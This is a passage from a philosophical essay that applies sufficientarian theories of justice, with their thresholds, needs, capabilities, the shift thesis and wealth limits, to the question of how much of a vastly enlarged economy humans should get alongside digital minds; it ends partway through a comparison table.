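A kind person would also feel for a rich person with a bad headache, which might suggest that compassion doesn't stop at any such level. Crisp classes that concern as mere benevolence. In a reply to the philosopher Larry Temkin, Crisp (2003) explains that the spectator has a "theorized" form of compassion, which tracks just claims, so objections that rely on the everyday virtue are unlikely to succeed. But if the spectator's compassion tracks just claims, we have to know who has a just claim before we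 can tell where the compassion ends.

Crisp also asks whether the spectator would set the threshold much higher on learning that the universe contains trillions of beings far better off than anyone on Earth. Humans under policy C are in almost exactly this position. Crisp finds the question hard, but has the intuition that about eighty good years on Earth would be "enough, and plausibly more than enough, for any being". If that is right, the success of digital minds does not raise the human threshold. But Crisp gives no argument for this intuition, and someone who had seen much better lives might not share it.

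On Crisp's account, however, someone whose life as a whole goes well can still fall below the threshold for a few days. Crisp imagines a rich woman whose life as a whole rates 100 but who is spending several days dying in pain, at a level of 5. We can either relieve her pain, which would raise her to 25 for those days, or help a poor person whose life is always at 30. Crisp thinks compassion favours the dying woman. So an ample average income would not by itself bring all humans up to Crisp's threshold, because some would still have terrible days.

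### Capabilities and freedom from duress

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum judges whether people have enough by their capabilities. She lists ten, including living a life of normal human length, bodily health, the use of imagination and thought, practical reason, affiliation with others, play, and control over one's political and material environment. Nussbaum argues that a life that lacks any of them falls short of human dignity, and that people from very different cultures could agree on this. She therefore holds that a just society brings everyone up to a threshold in each capability, and that more of one, such as play, can't compensate for a lack of another, such as health.

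Nussbaum's list specifies which capabilities matter but not how much of each is enough. She leaves the exact levels largely to each nation's political process, which is sensible for democracies with similar citizens but less reassuring if digital minds form most of the electorate.

Axelsen and Nielsen (2015), in *Freedom from Duress*, offer a more definite test. A person has enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of human life. Pressure is significant if it would impede any normal human being in that situation. The central areas include health, housing, education, critical thought, respectful social relations and political freedom. People need only the opportunity to succeed, so those who decline to use it still have enough.

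To show why they don't measure welfare or contentment, Axelsen and Nielsen imagine two countries with equal welfare. In Succeedia, everyone has good opportunities in all the central areas. In Squandaria, many people are in poor health or have never learned to think critically, but they make up for the lost welfare with superb facilities for counting blades of grass. Under a theory based on contentment, the two countries rank equally. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is plainly more just, since people can demand health care from others as a matter of justice, but not grass-counting.

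Temkin objects that sufficiency does not account for discrimination among people who have plenty. If an employer rejects a wealthy applicant because of their race, the employer wrongs the applicant, even though the applicant still has a good life. Axelsen and Nielsen reply that the applicant does not have enough, because discrimination damages social standing and self-respect. Wealth can't make up for this, they argue, because each central area of life has its own threshold.

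Axelsen and Nielsen deal with large inequalities in a similar way, through positional goods, whose value to one person depends on how much others have. If a country where everyone had one vote gave its aristocrats two, ordinary citizens would have as many votes as before but less influence and lower status, which would put them under duress. Having enough of a positional good requires near equality, but having enough food or housing doesn't, and they see no injustice in one person owning a mansion and a yacht while another has a decent flat.

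If 10 billion humans lived alongside a trillion digital minds and everyone had one vote, humans would cast about 1% of the votes. That would not count as duress by the test in the voting example, since each human would have the same influence and standing as any other voter. For humans to have half of the votes, each would need 100, which would put the digital minds in the position of the ordinary citizens in the example. Bostrom and Shulman think that once minds that reliably support any cause can be mass-produced, society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the creation of such minds. Of these two options, only regulation keeps both groups free from duress.

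Money can also buy influence. Axelsen and Nielsen concede that if society can't prevent great wealth from eroding poorer people's status and political power, those people may still be under duress. Humans could then have excellent housing and health on 0.01% of the wealth and still not have enough. Raising their share to 0.1% would hardly help, because they would need something close to parity. Laws that keep wealth out of politics would help them more than a larger share.

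### Universal needs

Accounts based on needs start from what everyone requires, whatever else they want. The social theorists Len Doyal and Ian Gough, for example, argue that all humans need health and autonomy because without them people can't participate fully in their society. The distinction between needs and luxuries has considerable moral force. Davies (2023), in *What Do 'Humans' Need?*, borrows the philosopher Henry Shue's example: it surely matters that some people produce carbon emissions by feeding their children and others by driving luxury cars.

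Davies argues, however, that too few needs are truly universal. Everyone needs oxygen, but a threshold at bare survival would class almost everything that makes life good as a luxury. Richer standards, such as being able to plan one's own life, are not universal. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot form long-term plans but can still live well, for instance because they are happy or have loving relationships. A theory that makes autonomy part of the threshold implies that these people can never have a good enough life.

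Some defenders of universal thresholds, including Nussbaum, reply that society should still bring people who will never reach the threshold as close to it as possible. Davies is not persuaded. Autonomy was an attractive threshold because reaching it makes a large moral difference, and that gives no reason to move someone closer if they will never reach it. Greater independence might even make the person's life worse. Davies suggests looking to people's own attitudes instead, and identifies two points that matter morally: being content with one's situation and finding it intolerable.

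Robert Huseby had already combined needs with contentment. The minimal threshold is the satisfaction of basic needs, and the maximal threshold is contentment with one's life. People below the minimal threshold have the most urgent claims, those between the two have weaker ones, and those above the maximal threshold have none. Axelsen and Nielsen object that adding a second threshold doesn't fix the problems with contentment as a standard, since a person who is content despite discrimination would still have no complaint. In the Danish article *Tilstrækkelighed og retfærdig fordeling*, Nielsen calls thresholds stacked on one scale vertical and separate thresholds for different parts of life horizontal. A theory could have both, with a minimal and a maximal level of health, of education and so on. Such a theory would answer the objection but would be harder to apply.

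### Too low or too high

Huseby's pair of thresholds is one response to a dilemma set out in *Shielding Sufficientarianism from the Shift* (Nielsen 2017). If enough means having one's basic needs met, a sufficientarian has to treat the gap between the super-rich and people who barely meet their needs as irrelevant to justice, which few people will accept. If enough means contentment, mild dissatisfaction and starvation both count as deficiencies, and the threshold doesn't reflect the special urgency of starvation. A high threshold may also be impossible for everyone to reach, or bringing everyone up to it may use up all the resources that people above it would otherwise enjoy.

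Shields's shift thesis makes a low threshold more acceptable, because reasons of another kind, such as fairness, still apply above it. Nielsen objects that Shields must then explain how to weigh those reasons against the reason to bring people up to the threshold. If fairness can outweigh that reason, little of sufficientarianism remains, and if it never can, the view is hard to distinguish from egalitarianism with an added concern for poverty.

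Policy C makes the problem with a low threshold worse. With humans at subsistence and digital minds holding 99.99% of astronomical wealth, the gap would be larger than any in history. *Re-evaluating Sufficientarianism*, a paper on the harms of inequality, notes that high income inequality is associated with poorer population health, lower social trust and less social mobility, and that these harms also affect people above the threshold. The evidence is correlational and comes from inequality among humans. People who rarely meet digital minds or compare themselves with them might be unaffected by how much digital minds own, but the findings would apply directly if most of the human share went to a few families.

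Abundance seems to help with the problem of high thresholds. If c is fixed, even a very high threshold becomes affordable once the economy is large enough. Huseby (2017), in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons*, notes that sufficiency is a satiable principle, meaning that it can be completely fulfilled, whereas there can always be more utility. Once society had fulfilled it, the remaining wealth would be free for other purposes.

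But Widerquist (2010), in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum*, gives a reason to doubt that this would ever happen. Rare, hard-to-prevent diseases and accidents keep pushing people below the threshold. If helping them always outweighs small benefits to people above it, society has to keep spending on harder and harder cases until nobody has more than enough.

Suppose illness and accidents push one person in 1,000, or 8.3 million people, below the threshold each year. Suppose also that society spends $1 trillion a year on prevention and cure, and that every tenfold increase in spending cuts the number of cases to a tenth. Reducing cases to fewer than one a year would take seven tenfold increases, bringing spending to $10 quintillion a year. In an economy a million times the size of today's, that is about 8% of output and more than 800 times what humans would receive under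 policy C. Lexical priority would also require the next tenfold increase, and the money would have to come from the digital minds.

So wealth alone does not remove the difficulty, though technology might. Bostrom and Shulman list perfect health and extreme longevity among the things advanced AI could give humans. If medicine could cure everything at a bounded cost, hard cases would stop arising. Giving shortfalls a finite weight would also end the escalation, because eventually another trillion dollars would prevent too little suffering to justify spending it.

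Security is a harder case than medicine. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars, revolutions and expropriations happened as often as in the past, but on the faster timescale of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausibly large number of them in a normal lifetime. Any plausible threshold includes reasonable safety from such events. The cost of that safety depends on whether stable institutions exist, and a person cannot buy those with a larger income.

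### Whether the line is arbitrary

For any threshold, one can ask why it isn't slightly higher or lower. The philosopher Richard Arneson wrote of Nussbaum's theory that no unique level, not even a broad thick line, seems to mark the point at which a person has enough. Moving the threshold can change which option is better. In one of Crisp's examples, the threshold is 25, one person is at 22, and everyone in another group is at 26. Under Crisp's principle, raising the one person to 24 is better than raising the whole group to 100. If the threshold were 21, everybody would already have enough, and the far larger gain to the group would be better under the utilitarian rule Crisp prefers above the threshold.

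Davies describes two ways a sufficientarian can defend a threshold. One is to argue that society has to draw a line somewhere and that a somewhat arbitrary one is acceptable, as with speed limits or the voting age. The other is to look for a point at which a small change in someone's circumstances makes a large moral difference. Crisp claims to have found such a point where compassion ends, and Davies finds one where a situation becomes just bearable. Davies's threshold seems more convincing because people can often tell when they have reached it. But it lies well below a good life, so it can't support a generous human share.

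A separate objection is that the threshold is vague. A threshold can be well justified and still have no sharp boundary, as with adulthood. Zameska, in a commentary on setting priorities in health care, replies that vagueness is not unique to sufficientarianism. That is true, but vagueness is a bigger problem for a theory that gives lexical priority to people just below the threshold than for one in which priority declines gradually.

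In a very rich world, moderate vagueness about the threshold would make little difference to the share humans need. Suppose nobody can decide whether enough is $50,000 or $100,000 a year. If output were a million times today's, providing the lower amount to 8.3 billion people would take about 0.00035% of it, and the higher amount about 0.0007%. Policy C covers either many times over, so society could choose the higher one. The vagueness becomes serious only if the plausible thresholds differ by factors of thousands or millions, which they might if having enough could include the kinds of life that only vast wealth makes possible.

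### The minimum levels that Bostrom and Shulman suggest

Bostrom and Shulman suggest three minimum levels for humanity's share of a good future. They find the case for all three plausible, but weaker for each successive level. The first is that everyone has access to at least a fantastically good life, including the option of "posthuman" development beyond present human capacities. The second is that each person gets at least one quadrillionth of the accessible universe's resources, provided that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third and most demanding is that existing humanity controls a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, broadly distributed.

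| Minimum | Total for 8.3 billion people | Does 0.01% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fantastically good life, with posthuman options | depends on what such a life costs | only if the economy is large enough |
| One quadrillionth of accessible resources each | about 0.0008% | yes, about 12 times over |
| 10% for existing humanity | 10% | no, it is a thousandth of what is required |

The 12-fold margin depends on the number of people. At a quadrillionth each, 0.01% is enough for 100 billion people, far more than are alive today. But Bostrom and Shulman also raise the possibility of counting past generations as equal beneficiaries, on the grounds that one can benefit the dead by carrying out their wishes. Around 117 billion humans have ever been born, and a quadrillionth for each comes to about 0.012%, slightly more than policy C provides.

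Only the fantastically good life is a sufficiency threshold, because it requires an absolute level of welfare for each individual. The 10% minimum is a claim to a share. No level of human welfare explains why the figure should be 10%, and humans could have far more than enough with much less. The minimum makes more sense as a claim about power, or about what humanity is owed for having been here first.

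The quadrillionth is less clear-cut. If the accessible universe contains a fixed quantity of matter and energy, a quadrillionth of it is also fixed, so this minimum would not rise with economic growth. But Bostrom and Shulman don't derive it from anything a person needs. If 10^20 stars are within reach, it comes to 100,000 stars per person, and someone with 50,000 would still have enough by a sufficientarian's standard. It is also a claim to a share, though it guarantees a portion to each person and not just to humanity as a whole.

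The fantastically good life is a kind of threshold, but no philosophical account sets the threshold that high. Such a life goes well beyond needs, and beyond what most people could reasonably be content with. Crisp thinks eighty good years are enough, and Nussbaum's list requires a life of normal length. Axelsen and Nielsen say that a person is not under duress merely because others have more perfectly enhanced health. Their account could require posthuman options only if enhancement became positional, so that people without it could no longer win respect or take part in politics.

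A sufficientarian can insist on a good human life for everyone, but needs a further reason to insist on a fantastic one. One practical reason is that, if total wealth is astronomical, providing much more than enough takes almost nothing from anyone else and protects against having set the threshold too low.

### One threshold for very different minds

Digital minds might have capacities far beyond those of any human, so it is not obvious that the same threshold can apply to both. Crisp discusses a similar problem with humans and dogs. Suppose the threshold is a welfare level of 5. A thousand humans in considerable pain are at 6, and a perfectly contented dog is at 3 because a dog's life contains fewer goods. Relieving the pain would raise the humans to 20, and better biscuits would raise the dog to 4. Crisp's principle favours giving the dog better biscuits over relieving the humans' pain,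 because only the dog is below the threshold.

Suppose digital minds stand to humans as humans stand to dogs in this example. A single high threshold would then protect humans extremely well. If having enough meant reaching a level of welfare that only super-beneficiaries can reach, every human would always be below the threshold, and the smallest non-trivial improvement to a human life would take priority over any gain to digital minds above it. This is hard to believe, and it would also oblige humans to put dogs before themselves.

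A single threshold at the level of a good human life avoids that result, but gives digital minds surprisingly little. Crisp meant his judgment that eighty good years are enough to apply to any being. A digital mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human would experience eighty subjective years in about 29 days. After that, its wish to go on living would no longer call for compassion in Crisp's sense, however cheap it was to keep running.

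Crisp mentions an alternative from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who compares how well an individual is doing with the lives open to it, given its psychological capacities, and with the lives of others in certain comparison classes. A contented dog is not unfortunate by this standard. But applying the standard to digital minds could be ruinous for humans. Suppose having enough means reaching half of one's potential welfare. A human at 90 out of a possible 100 would then have enough, while a digital mind at 10,000 out of a possible million would not, even though it would be a hundred times better off than any human could be. The digital mind's owner could also increase its claims at will by upgrading its capacity for welfare.

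Nielsen has an argument that might block such claims. If a welfare level of 5 already includes a stable income, autonomy, decent housing, good health and good schools for one's children, Nielsen argues, it is meaningless to speak of a person at 1,000, who would need 200 times as much of each. Justice is concerned with deficiencies, and someone at 5 has none. This argument is persuasive for humans but weaker for digital minds, since a mind that lived 200 excellent lives one after another would have 200 times as much in an intelligible sense. Nielsen can still maintain that a mind with only one excellent life has no deficiency, and that seems right.

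The most promising solution is to set different thresholds for different kinds of mind, based on what a good life requires for each kind rather than on a fraction of its potential. Davies makes a similar proposal for people with different cognitive capacities, arguing that autonomy matters greatly to those who can exercise it but that others can live well without it. All minds with welfare could still share a lower threshold, at the point where life becomes intolerable. Above that threshold, a human needs food, company and a home, while a digital mind might need computing power and protection against unwanted copying or deletion.

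Separate thresholds need not be discriminatory. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever their brains are made of. They add that equal status doesn't require identical treatment when the beings' interests differ. Where the interests are the same, the threshold should be the same. A faithful emulation of a human brain would need company, freedom and a home just as the original person does, but it could have them in a virtual world at a much lower cost.

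## Thought experiments about wealth above the threshold

In a very rich economy, giving everyone enough takes a tiny share of output. Suppose output is a million times today's, and 10 billion humans live alongside a trillion digital minds. Suppose also that a human needs $1 million a year to have enough and a digital mind needs 1/120 as much, the ratio in Shulman and Bostrom's hypothetical energy budget. Bringing them all to their thresholds then takes about 0.015% of output. A theory that deals only with the threshold therefore leaves the other 99.985% undivided.

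Philosophers have tested their views about wealth above the threshold mainly on imaginary cases in which everyone is at least comfortable. They weren't thinking of digital minds when they designed these cases, and some of the cases are poor analogies for dividing wealth between digital minds and humans.

### Reasons to ignore inequality among the well off

Frankfurt observes that the gap between rich and poor troubles most people, but even a large gap between the rich and the well-to-do does not. He infers that poverty troubles them because the poor have too little, not because others have more. If someone's life is fulfilling and more money wouldn't relieve any of their sorrows, we don't usually take a moral interest in how their income compares with anyone else's.

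Crisp used a similar reaction to argue against giving priority to the worse off at every level of welfare. Suppose that raising someone from level 1 to level 2 counts for 100, raising them from 2 to 3 counts for 99, and so on down to 3 for raising them from 98 to 99. Ten people are in pain at level 1, and 15,000 are flourishing at level 98. Relieving the pain would raise the ten to level 51, which scores 37,750. Giving each of the 15,000 a really good chocolate would raise them to level 99, which scores 45,000, so this rule favours the chocolates.

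A defender of priority could avoid this result by making the number of beneficiaries count for less when they are better off. Crisp tests that repair with the Beverly Hills case, in which the benefits are fine wines and the figures are levels of welfare:

| | 10 Rich | 10,000 Super-rich |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets wine | 80 | 90 |
| The Rich get Lafite 1982 | 82 | 90 |
| The Super-rich get Latour 1982 | 80 | 92 |

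If the number of people who benefit matters little enough at these levels, the ten Rich get their wine and 10,000 people go without. Crisp finds this somewhat absurd and draws the stronger conclusion that, above a certain level, being worse off than others gives a person no priority at all. On his view, there would be no reason to favour the Rich even if the two groups were the same size.

Frankfurt's principle gives no reason to serve one group rather than the other. But Crisp thinks it plausible to maximise total welfare above the threshold, which favours the Super-rich because they would gain 20,000 units in total and the Rich only 20. If all humans and digital minds have enough, then under Crisp's rule the whole surplus goes to super-beneficiaries, while Frankfurt's principle gives them no claim to any of it.

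The welfare gap in the Beverly Hills case, 80 versus 90, is also much smaller than the gap would be under the split. In the economy described above, policy C gives the average digital mind about 100 times the resources of the average human. If the digital mind also gets 120 times as much welfare from each unit, it is about 12,000 times as well off. At that ratio, if the Rich were at 80, the Super-rich would be at nearly a million. The larger gap makes no difference to Crisp, whose threshold is absolute, but a reader unconcerned by the original gap might care about this one.

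### Other explanations of the Beverly Hills reaction

Temkin is an egalitarian who thinks it is unfair, and therefore bad, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. *Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin 2003) offers two ways for an egalitarian to accept Crisp's reaction but not his conclusion. One is that the names of the groups mislead readers. They picture an actor who earns $1 million a film and an actress who earns $20 million, assume that neither lacks anything, and so treat them as equally well off. But the case works only if the actor's life really is worse.

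Temkin's other explanation depends on how one measures inequality. One measure adds up everyone's distance from the median. In the real world, the Rich and the Super-rich are both far above the median, so raising a person in either group by two units increases inequality by the same amount.

Neither explanation applies to the division between humans and digital minds. Super-beneficiaries in the example have more welfare than humans, not just more money. Since they outnumber humans a hundred to one, the median individual is a digital mind, and humans are far below the median. A benefit to a human reduces inequality, while the same benefit to a digital mind above the median increases it. An egalitarian who doesn't care which film star gets the wine can still care a great deal about who gets the surplus.

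In *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Hickey (2023) raises a different objection, arguing that a world whose remaining problem is which wealthy people should get vintage wine lacks moderate scarcity. Following John Rawls, many philosophers hold that principles of justice apply only under moderate scarcity, when cooperation is worthwhile but can't satisfy everybody's demands. If Hickey is right, the lack of concern for the Rich may show only that questions of justice no longer arise in such a world, and it would be no evidence against equality or priority.

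The wealth in policy C might not end scarcity, even if it satisfied every human demand, because digital minds could still benefit from more and copying could keep adding claimants. In that case, somebody would still lose whenever somebody else gained. On Hickey's view, principles of justice would apply to the surplus, and our reactions to a world without scarcity would be a poor guide to dividing it.

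### How fairness bears on the human share

Under Temkin's idea of fairness, humans have a serious complaint about the split, since nobody chooses to be born human. Digital minds may produce welfare more efficiently, but they did nothing to deserve that advantage. But Temkin sees nothing bad, as far as equality is concerned, when parents or citizens freely make sacrifices so that their descendants will be better off than they are. Humans who knowingly created digital minds and wanted them to flourish would be in much the same position, unlike humans who opposed the plan or were born after it.

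Fairness also doesn't settle how much humans should get. Temkin, a pluralist, counts equality as one ideal among several and allows that benefiting the 10,000 Super-rich may be better overall. Such a pluralist would give humans more of the surplus than a utilitarian would, but could still give most of it to digital minds if they gained enough from it.

Crisp suspects that concern about comparative fairness comes from envy. Temkin replies that egalitarians who feel guilty about their own good fortune can hardly envy it, and that people object to the privileges of ancient clan leaders without wanting to have lived like them. Vandamme (2017), in *Why not More Equality?*, adds that a judgment about justice can be correct even if it comes from an unattractive motive. In his rejoinder to Temkin, Crisp also tries to explain one pair of examples by desert instead of fairness, on the grounds that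 an impartial spectator may feel less compassion for a person who is less deserving of help. But desert can't explain a worry about how wealth is divided between humans and digital minds, because being human doesn't make anyone less deserving.

### Objections to the negative thesis

Casal objects that, under the negative thesis, the gap between the super-rich and people who barely have enough does not matter. She discusses hybrid theories that keep the threshold but add a rule for inequality above it. Under one such rule, inequality is objectionable when it is due to luck but not when people have chosen it. Another gives priority to the worse off.

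Arneson made a related criticism in a 2005 essay subtitled "'Good Enough' Is Not Good Enough." According to Basili and colleagues, Arneson, Casal and other critics doubt that one level could meet both of sufficientarians' requirements: that helping people below it takes priority over everything else, and that inequality above it is irrelevant. The dilemma between low and high thresholds arises from these two requirements.

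Shields presses the point with a case about taxes. Everyone has enough, but some people are billionaires while others are much poorer and merely content. The state needs revenue and can raise it without pushing anyone below the threshold. Suppose one person has $1 billion, a thousand people have $200,000 each, and $100,000 is enough. The state needs $50 million. It can take 5% of the billionaire's fortune or $50,000 from each of the others, a quarter of what they own. The negative thesis provides no objection to the second tax, even though it takes a larger share from people who can afford it less.

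The same problem would arise with expenses that humans and digital minds share, such as courts and defence. In the economy described above, policy C gives humans an average of $1.2 million a year. If $1 million is enough and every human had the average, a government could tax each of them $200,000 without leaving anyone short. That tax would take a sixth of all human income and raise $2 quadrillion, which digital minds could pay with about 0.002% of their income. A strict sufficientarian would have no reason to prefer taxing the digital minds, and every new expense could fall on humans until they were down to the threshold.

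The tax case hurts sufficientarianism more than the Beverly Hills case helps it, because the tax case concerns burdens. Many people care who pays for a public service even if they don't care who gets an extra luxury. A sufficientarian could treat an unfair tax as an insult that damages the poorer group's standing, as Axelsen and Nielsen do with discrimination. But the objection would then depend on how humans feel about the tax or how others see them, when the obvious complaint is that the richer party could pay more easily.

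### What the shift thesis adds

Shields responds to these problems by replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis. For an ordinary prioritarian, giving a person one more unit of welfare matters less as the person becomes better off, and the rate of this decline changes smoothly. Under the shift thesis, the rate changes abruptly at the threshold.

For example, suppose the threshold is at level 10. One more unit counts for 100 at level 0, and this weight falls by 9 with each level until it reaches 10 at the threshold. The thesis requires a sudden change at that point but leaves open what comes next. Here are two possibilities:

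- The weight keeps falling, but by only 0.01 per level. Raising a human from 20 to 21 then counts for about 10, and raising a digital mind from 500 to 620 counts for about 540.
- The weight falls with the square of a person's level, so it is a quarter as large at level 20 as at level 10. The human's gain then counts for about 2.4 and the digital mind's for about 0.4.

If the same resources could produce either gain, the slower decline favours the digital mind and the faster decline favours the human. Both rates satisfy the shift thesis, so a person can accept Shields's view and still not know how to divide the surplus.

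The source of the shift might narrow this down. Shields appeals to satiable reasons, an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. For example, the reason to give someone money for a bus ticket is fully met once they have the fare, and only other reasons remain. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, describes another possible source in Shields's work. One reason may weaken as people get richer while another stays constant, and the shift occurs where the constant reason becomes the stronger.

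Huseby argues in *Sufficient Autonomy and Satiable Reasons* that satiable reasons may lead back to the negative thesis. Shields's main example of a good that people should have enough of is autonomy. If autonomy is fully satiable, Huseby says, people reach satiation only when more options or better judgment would make no practical difference to their lives, and then there is no reason to give them more autonomy. They might enjoy extra options for some other reason, but giving them options for that reason would be like giving a perfectly nourished person more vitamin D to improve their tan, which does nothing for their nutrition.

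Huseby's point applies directly to surplus wealth. If humans and digital minds both have all the autonomy, security and health that justice requires, any reason to give the remaining wealth to super-beneficiaries must come from some other value, such as happiness. The shift thesis is compatible with such a value but doesn't establish one.

### Nielsen's defence of indifference

Nielsen thinks sufficientarians gave up the negative thesis too easily. One of Shield's examples sets the threshold at 5 and offers two outcomes. In the first, five people are at 1,000 and one is at 3. In the second, all six are at 5. Sufficientarians who give priority to people below the threshold choose the second. Nielsen points out that this is hardly embarrassing, because egalitarians and people who put the worst off first would make the same choice.

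A harder version raises the sixth person from 3 to 5. The unequal outcome is now better for five people and worse for nobody, but a strict sufficientarian still can't prefer it. Nielsen accepts this and calls the outcomes incomparable. Nielsen thinks it is a mistake to compare goods above the threshold with goods below it by subtracting welfare levels. Going from 996 to 1,000 is the same numerical gain as going from 1 to 5, but four loaves of bread have a different kind of value to someone who is starving than to someone with a full larder.

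The bread example supports giving priority to the hungry, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that extra goods don't matter to justice once everyone has eaten. In the division between humans and digital minds, Nielsen's position implies that leaving 99.985% of the wealth idle would be no less just than using it to give a trillion minds wonderful lives, as long as everyone had enough either way. Nielsen can reasonably reply that waste is objectionable for reasons other than justice, such as benevolence, but then the case for giving digital minds the surplus rests on benevolence rather than sufficiency.

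Nielsen has since moved part of the way towards Shields. *Multiple Threshold Sufficientarianism* (Nielsen 2025) defends the "umbel view", which sets several thresholds in each of several spheres of life and borrows Shields's idea of a shift at each threshold. Basic needs have absolute priority. Beyond them, the spheres are incommensurable, so the theory often doesn't determine which shortfall to address first. Nielsen is still completely indifferent to inequality, but only when nobody is below any threshold. Humans could therefore object to the split if they lacked political standing, but not once they were above every threshold.

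### Indifference and agnosticism

Some sufficientarians reject claims about inequality above the threshold, and others don't make any. Vandamme calls the first attitude indifference and the second agnosticism. Frankfurt is indifferent, because he thinks such inequality isn't unjust. Shields is agnostic, because he thinks some further principle may apply but doesn't choose between equality, priority and the other candidates. Vandamme compares this position to feminism, which can identify a particular kind of injustice without offering a complete theory of a just society.

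An indifferent sufficientarian can defend policy C by telling humans that they have no complaint of justice once they have enough, but an agnostic can't, because a complaint based on equality might be sound.

Vandamme suggests three practical reasons for leaving the question open. Deprivation is more urgent than inequality among comfortable people. A decent minimum for everybody may be easier to achieve politically than equality. And a principle of sufficiency is a clearer guide, since under it we should help anyone who is deprived without first weighing several other values.

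These are good reasons in a world with a great deal of poverty. Vandamme warns against assuming that we will never face the question of further inequality because giving everyone enough will take centuries. Under the split, the question could arise much sooner. At 30% annual growth, an economy would be a million times larger after about 53 years. The surplus would then be nearly all of the world's wealth, and leaving its distribution open would let whoever had the most power decide who gets it.

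Vandamme also mentions that people who have more than enough, and would still have more than enough under a sufficiency rule, have an interest in believing that others can claim only enough. This bias is easy to overlook. Professional philosophers are often in this position. Digital minds with 99.99% of the wealth would be too, as would humans who kept everything under policy A and promised digital minds a decent minimum.

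### More than one threshold

Timmer uses the term "range principle" for a rule that distributes benefits among people on the same side of a threshold. Once everyone has enough, the division of any surplus depends entirely on the range principle for people above the threshold, and a theory without one doesn't specify how to divide the surplus.

One way to fill this gap is to add more thresholds. Hickey describes a recent proposal from Huseby with two thresholds, a lower one that is especially important to reach and a higher one above which justice no longer applies. Anyone below the higher threshold has absolute priority over anyone above it. This answers the criticism that one threshold can't have both properties.

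The proposal could be expensive for digital minds. Suppose a human needs $1 million a year to reach the lower level but $100 million to reach the higher one. With today's population, 0.01% of output would bring every human to the higher level only once the economy was about 70 million times its present size. Until then, humans would have a claim to more than C gives them, and this claim would take priority over any gain to a digital mind already above the higher level.

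Cholewa's *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills* (2024) re-examines Crisp's case under three more detailed descriptions and proposes a different pair of thresholds. One is fixed and objective, like Crisp's, and the other is dynamic and based on relative fairness. Under a dynamic threshold, humans' claim on the surplus could grow as digital minds pulled further ahead, even if human lives got no worse.

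In *The Multi-Threshold Generalized Sufficientarianism and Level-Oligarchy*, Nakada and Sakamoto (2024) study rankings of outcomes for a fixed population when there can be multiple thresholds. They assume symmetry, separability and the strong Pareto principle, which also appear in other formal work on sufficiency. They also assume that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one, without reversing their positions, never makes things worse. A mild continuity condition rules out abrupt changes in the ranking except at thresholds. Every complete and consistent ranking that meets these conditions divides the scale of welfare into bands and compares outcomes by the lowest band first, using higher bands only to break ties. Within a band, it adds up people's welfare, usually giving more weight to gains at lower levels.

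With no thresholds, there is only one band, and the ranking is a form of utilitarianism, possibly with extra weight for the worse off. If there is a threshold between any two levels of welfare, the ranking becomes leximin, which compares outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, then breaks ties by the second worst off, and so on. Ordinary sufficientarianism, with one threshold, lies between the two. Nakada and Sakamoto conclude that the difference between utilitarianism and leximin is how much continuity the ranking has.

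In one thought experiment, a human is at level 50 and a thousand digital minds are at level 500. The same resources could raise the human by 1 or each digital mind by 100. If the only threshold is at 10, everyone is in the top band. Without extra weight for the worse off, the digital minds get the resources, because their total gain of 100,000 outweighs the human's gain of 1. If there is another threshold at 100, the human is in a lower band and gets the resources, however much the digital minds would gain.

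The result is also a problem for strict indifference. Under the strong Pareto principle, an outcome is better if someone gains and nobody loses. A strict sufficientarian rejects this principle above the threshold. Anyone who accepts it, along with the other conditions, has to rank ways of using the surplus even when everyone has enough.

### An upper limit on wealth

Sufficientarians could also restrict how much anyone may have. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns introduced the term limitarianism for the view that it is wrong to have more than a certain amount of wealth. Hickey argues that sufficientarians should adopt such a limit alongside their threshold. The limit would let them say that the gap between $60,000 and $65,000 doesn't matter but that the gap between $15,000 and $1 million does, if $1 million is above the limit. It would also determine who has to pay to bring others up to the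 threshold.

On this combined view, people are entitled to whatever they need to reach the floor. They may hold wealth between the floor and the ceiling but have no right to demand it, and they must give up anything above the ceiling. If digital minds acquired moderate fortunes first, they would do nothing wrong by keeping them, and the same would be true of humans.

There are two main arguments for limiting wealth. The first is that the excess wealth of the very rich could meet other people's urgent needs. It no longer applies once everyone has enough, and Robeyns offered limitarianism as a theory for a world in which many people don't. The second is that great fortunes undermine democracy by buying political power. It would still apply to the surplus, and to digital minds as much as to human billionaires.

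Hickey tentatively suggests that any sufficientarian is committed to some limit on how much one person may have. If ten people share thirty units and each is entitled to two, nobody may have more than twelve, because the other nine need eighteen. That is true, but the limit is so high that it would hardly constrain anyone under the split, since one digital mind could take the entire surplus and still leave everyone else their minimum.

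Suppose a tighter limit prevented any individual from receiving more than $10 million a year. In the economy described above, 10 billion humans and a trillion digital minds could then receive only about 8% of output. Nobody could own the other 92%, so it would have to go unused or belong to everyone in common. Alternatively, digital minds could copy themselves until there were about 12 trillion individuals, each with $10 million. Digital minds as a group could then still hold over 99.9% of the wealth, so the limit would need to be combined with a limit on copying.

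A limit could apply to wealth or to welfare. If a digital mind can flourish on 1/120 of what a human needs, a wealth limit set at the cost of a flourishing life would allow it 1/120 as much wealth as a human. A welfare limit would be even harsher for super-beneficiaries, because it would stop them from using the ability that gives utilitarians a reason to favour them.

### Dividing the same surplus by different principles

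The human share under each principle depends on how many digital minds there are. Let N be the number of humans, M the number of digital minds, and e the welfare a digital mind gets from a unit of resources, as a multiple of what a human gets. Suppose e is 120, welfare is proportional to resources, and the economy is large enough for the cost of meeting the thresholds to be negligible.

The mild priority rule in the table adds up the square roots of individuals' welfare. If humans together receive x and digital minds together receive y, the total is √(Nx) + √(eMy), which is greatest when humans get N/(N + eM) of the resources. Equal welfare requires a human share of eN/(eN + M), and so does putting the worst off first.

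| Principle for the surplus | Who receives it | Human share with 100 digital minds per human | Human share with 100 billion per human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict indifference | anyone | any share | any share |
| Greatest total welfare | super-beneficiaries | almost zero | almost zero |
| Mild priority to the worse off | mostly digital minds | 0.008% | 1 part in 12 trillion |
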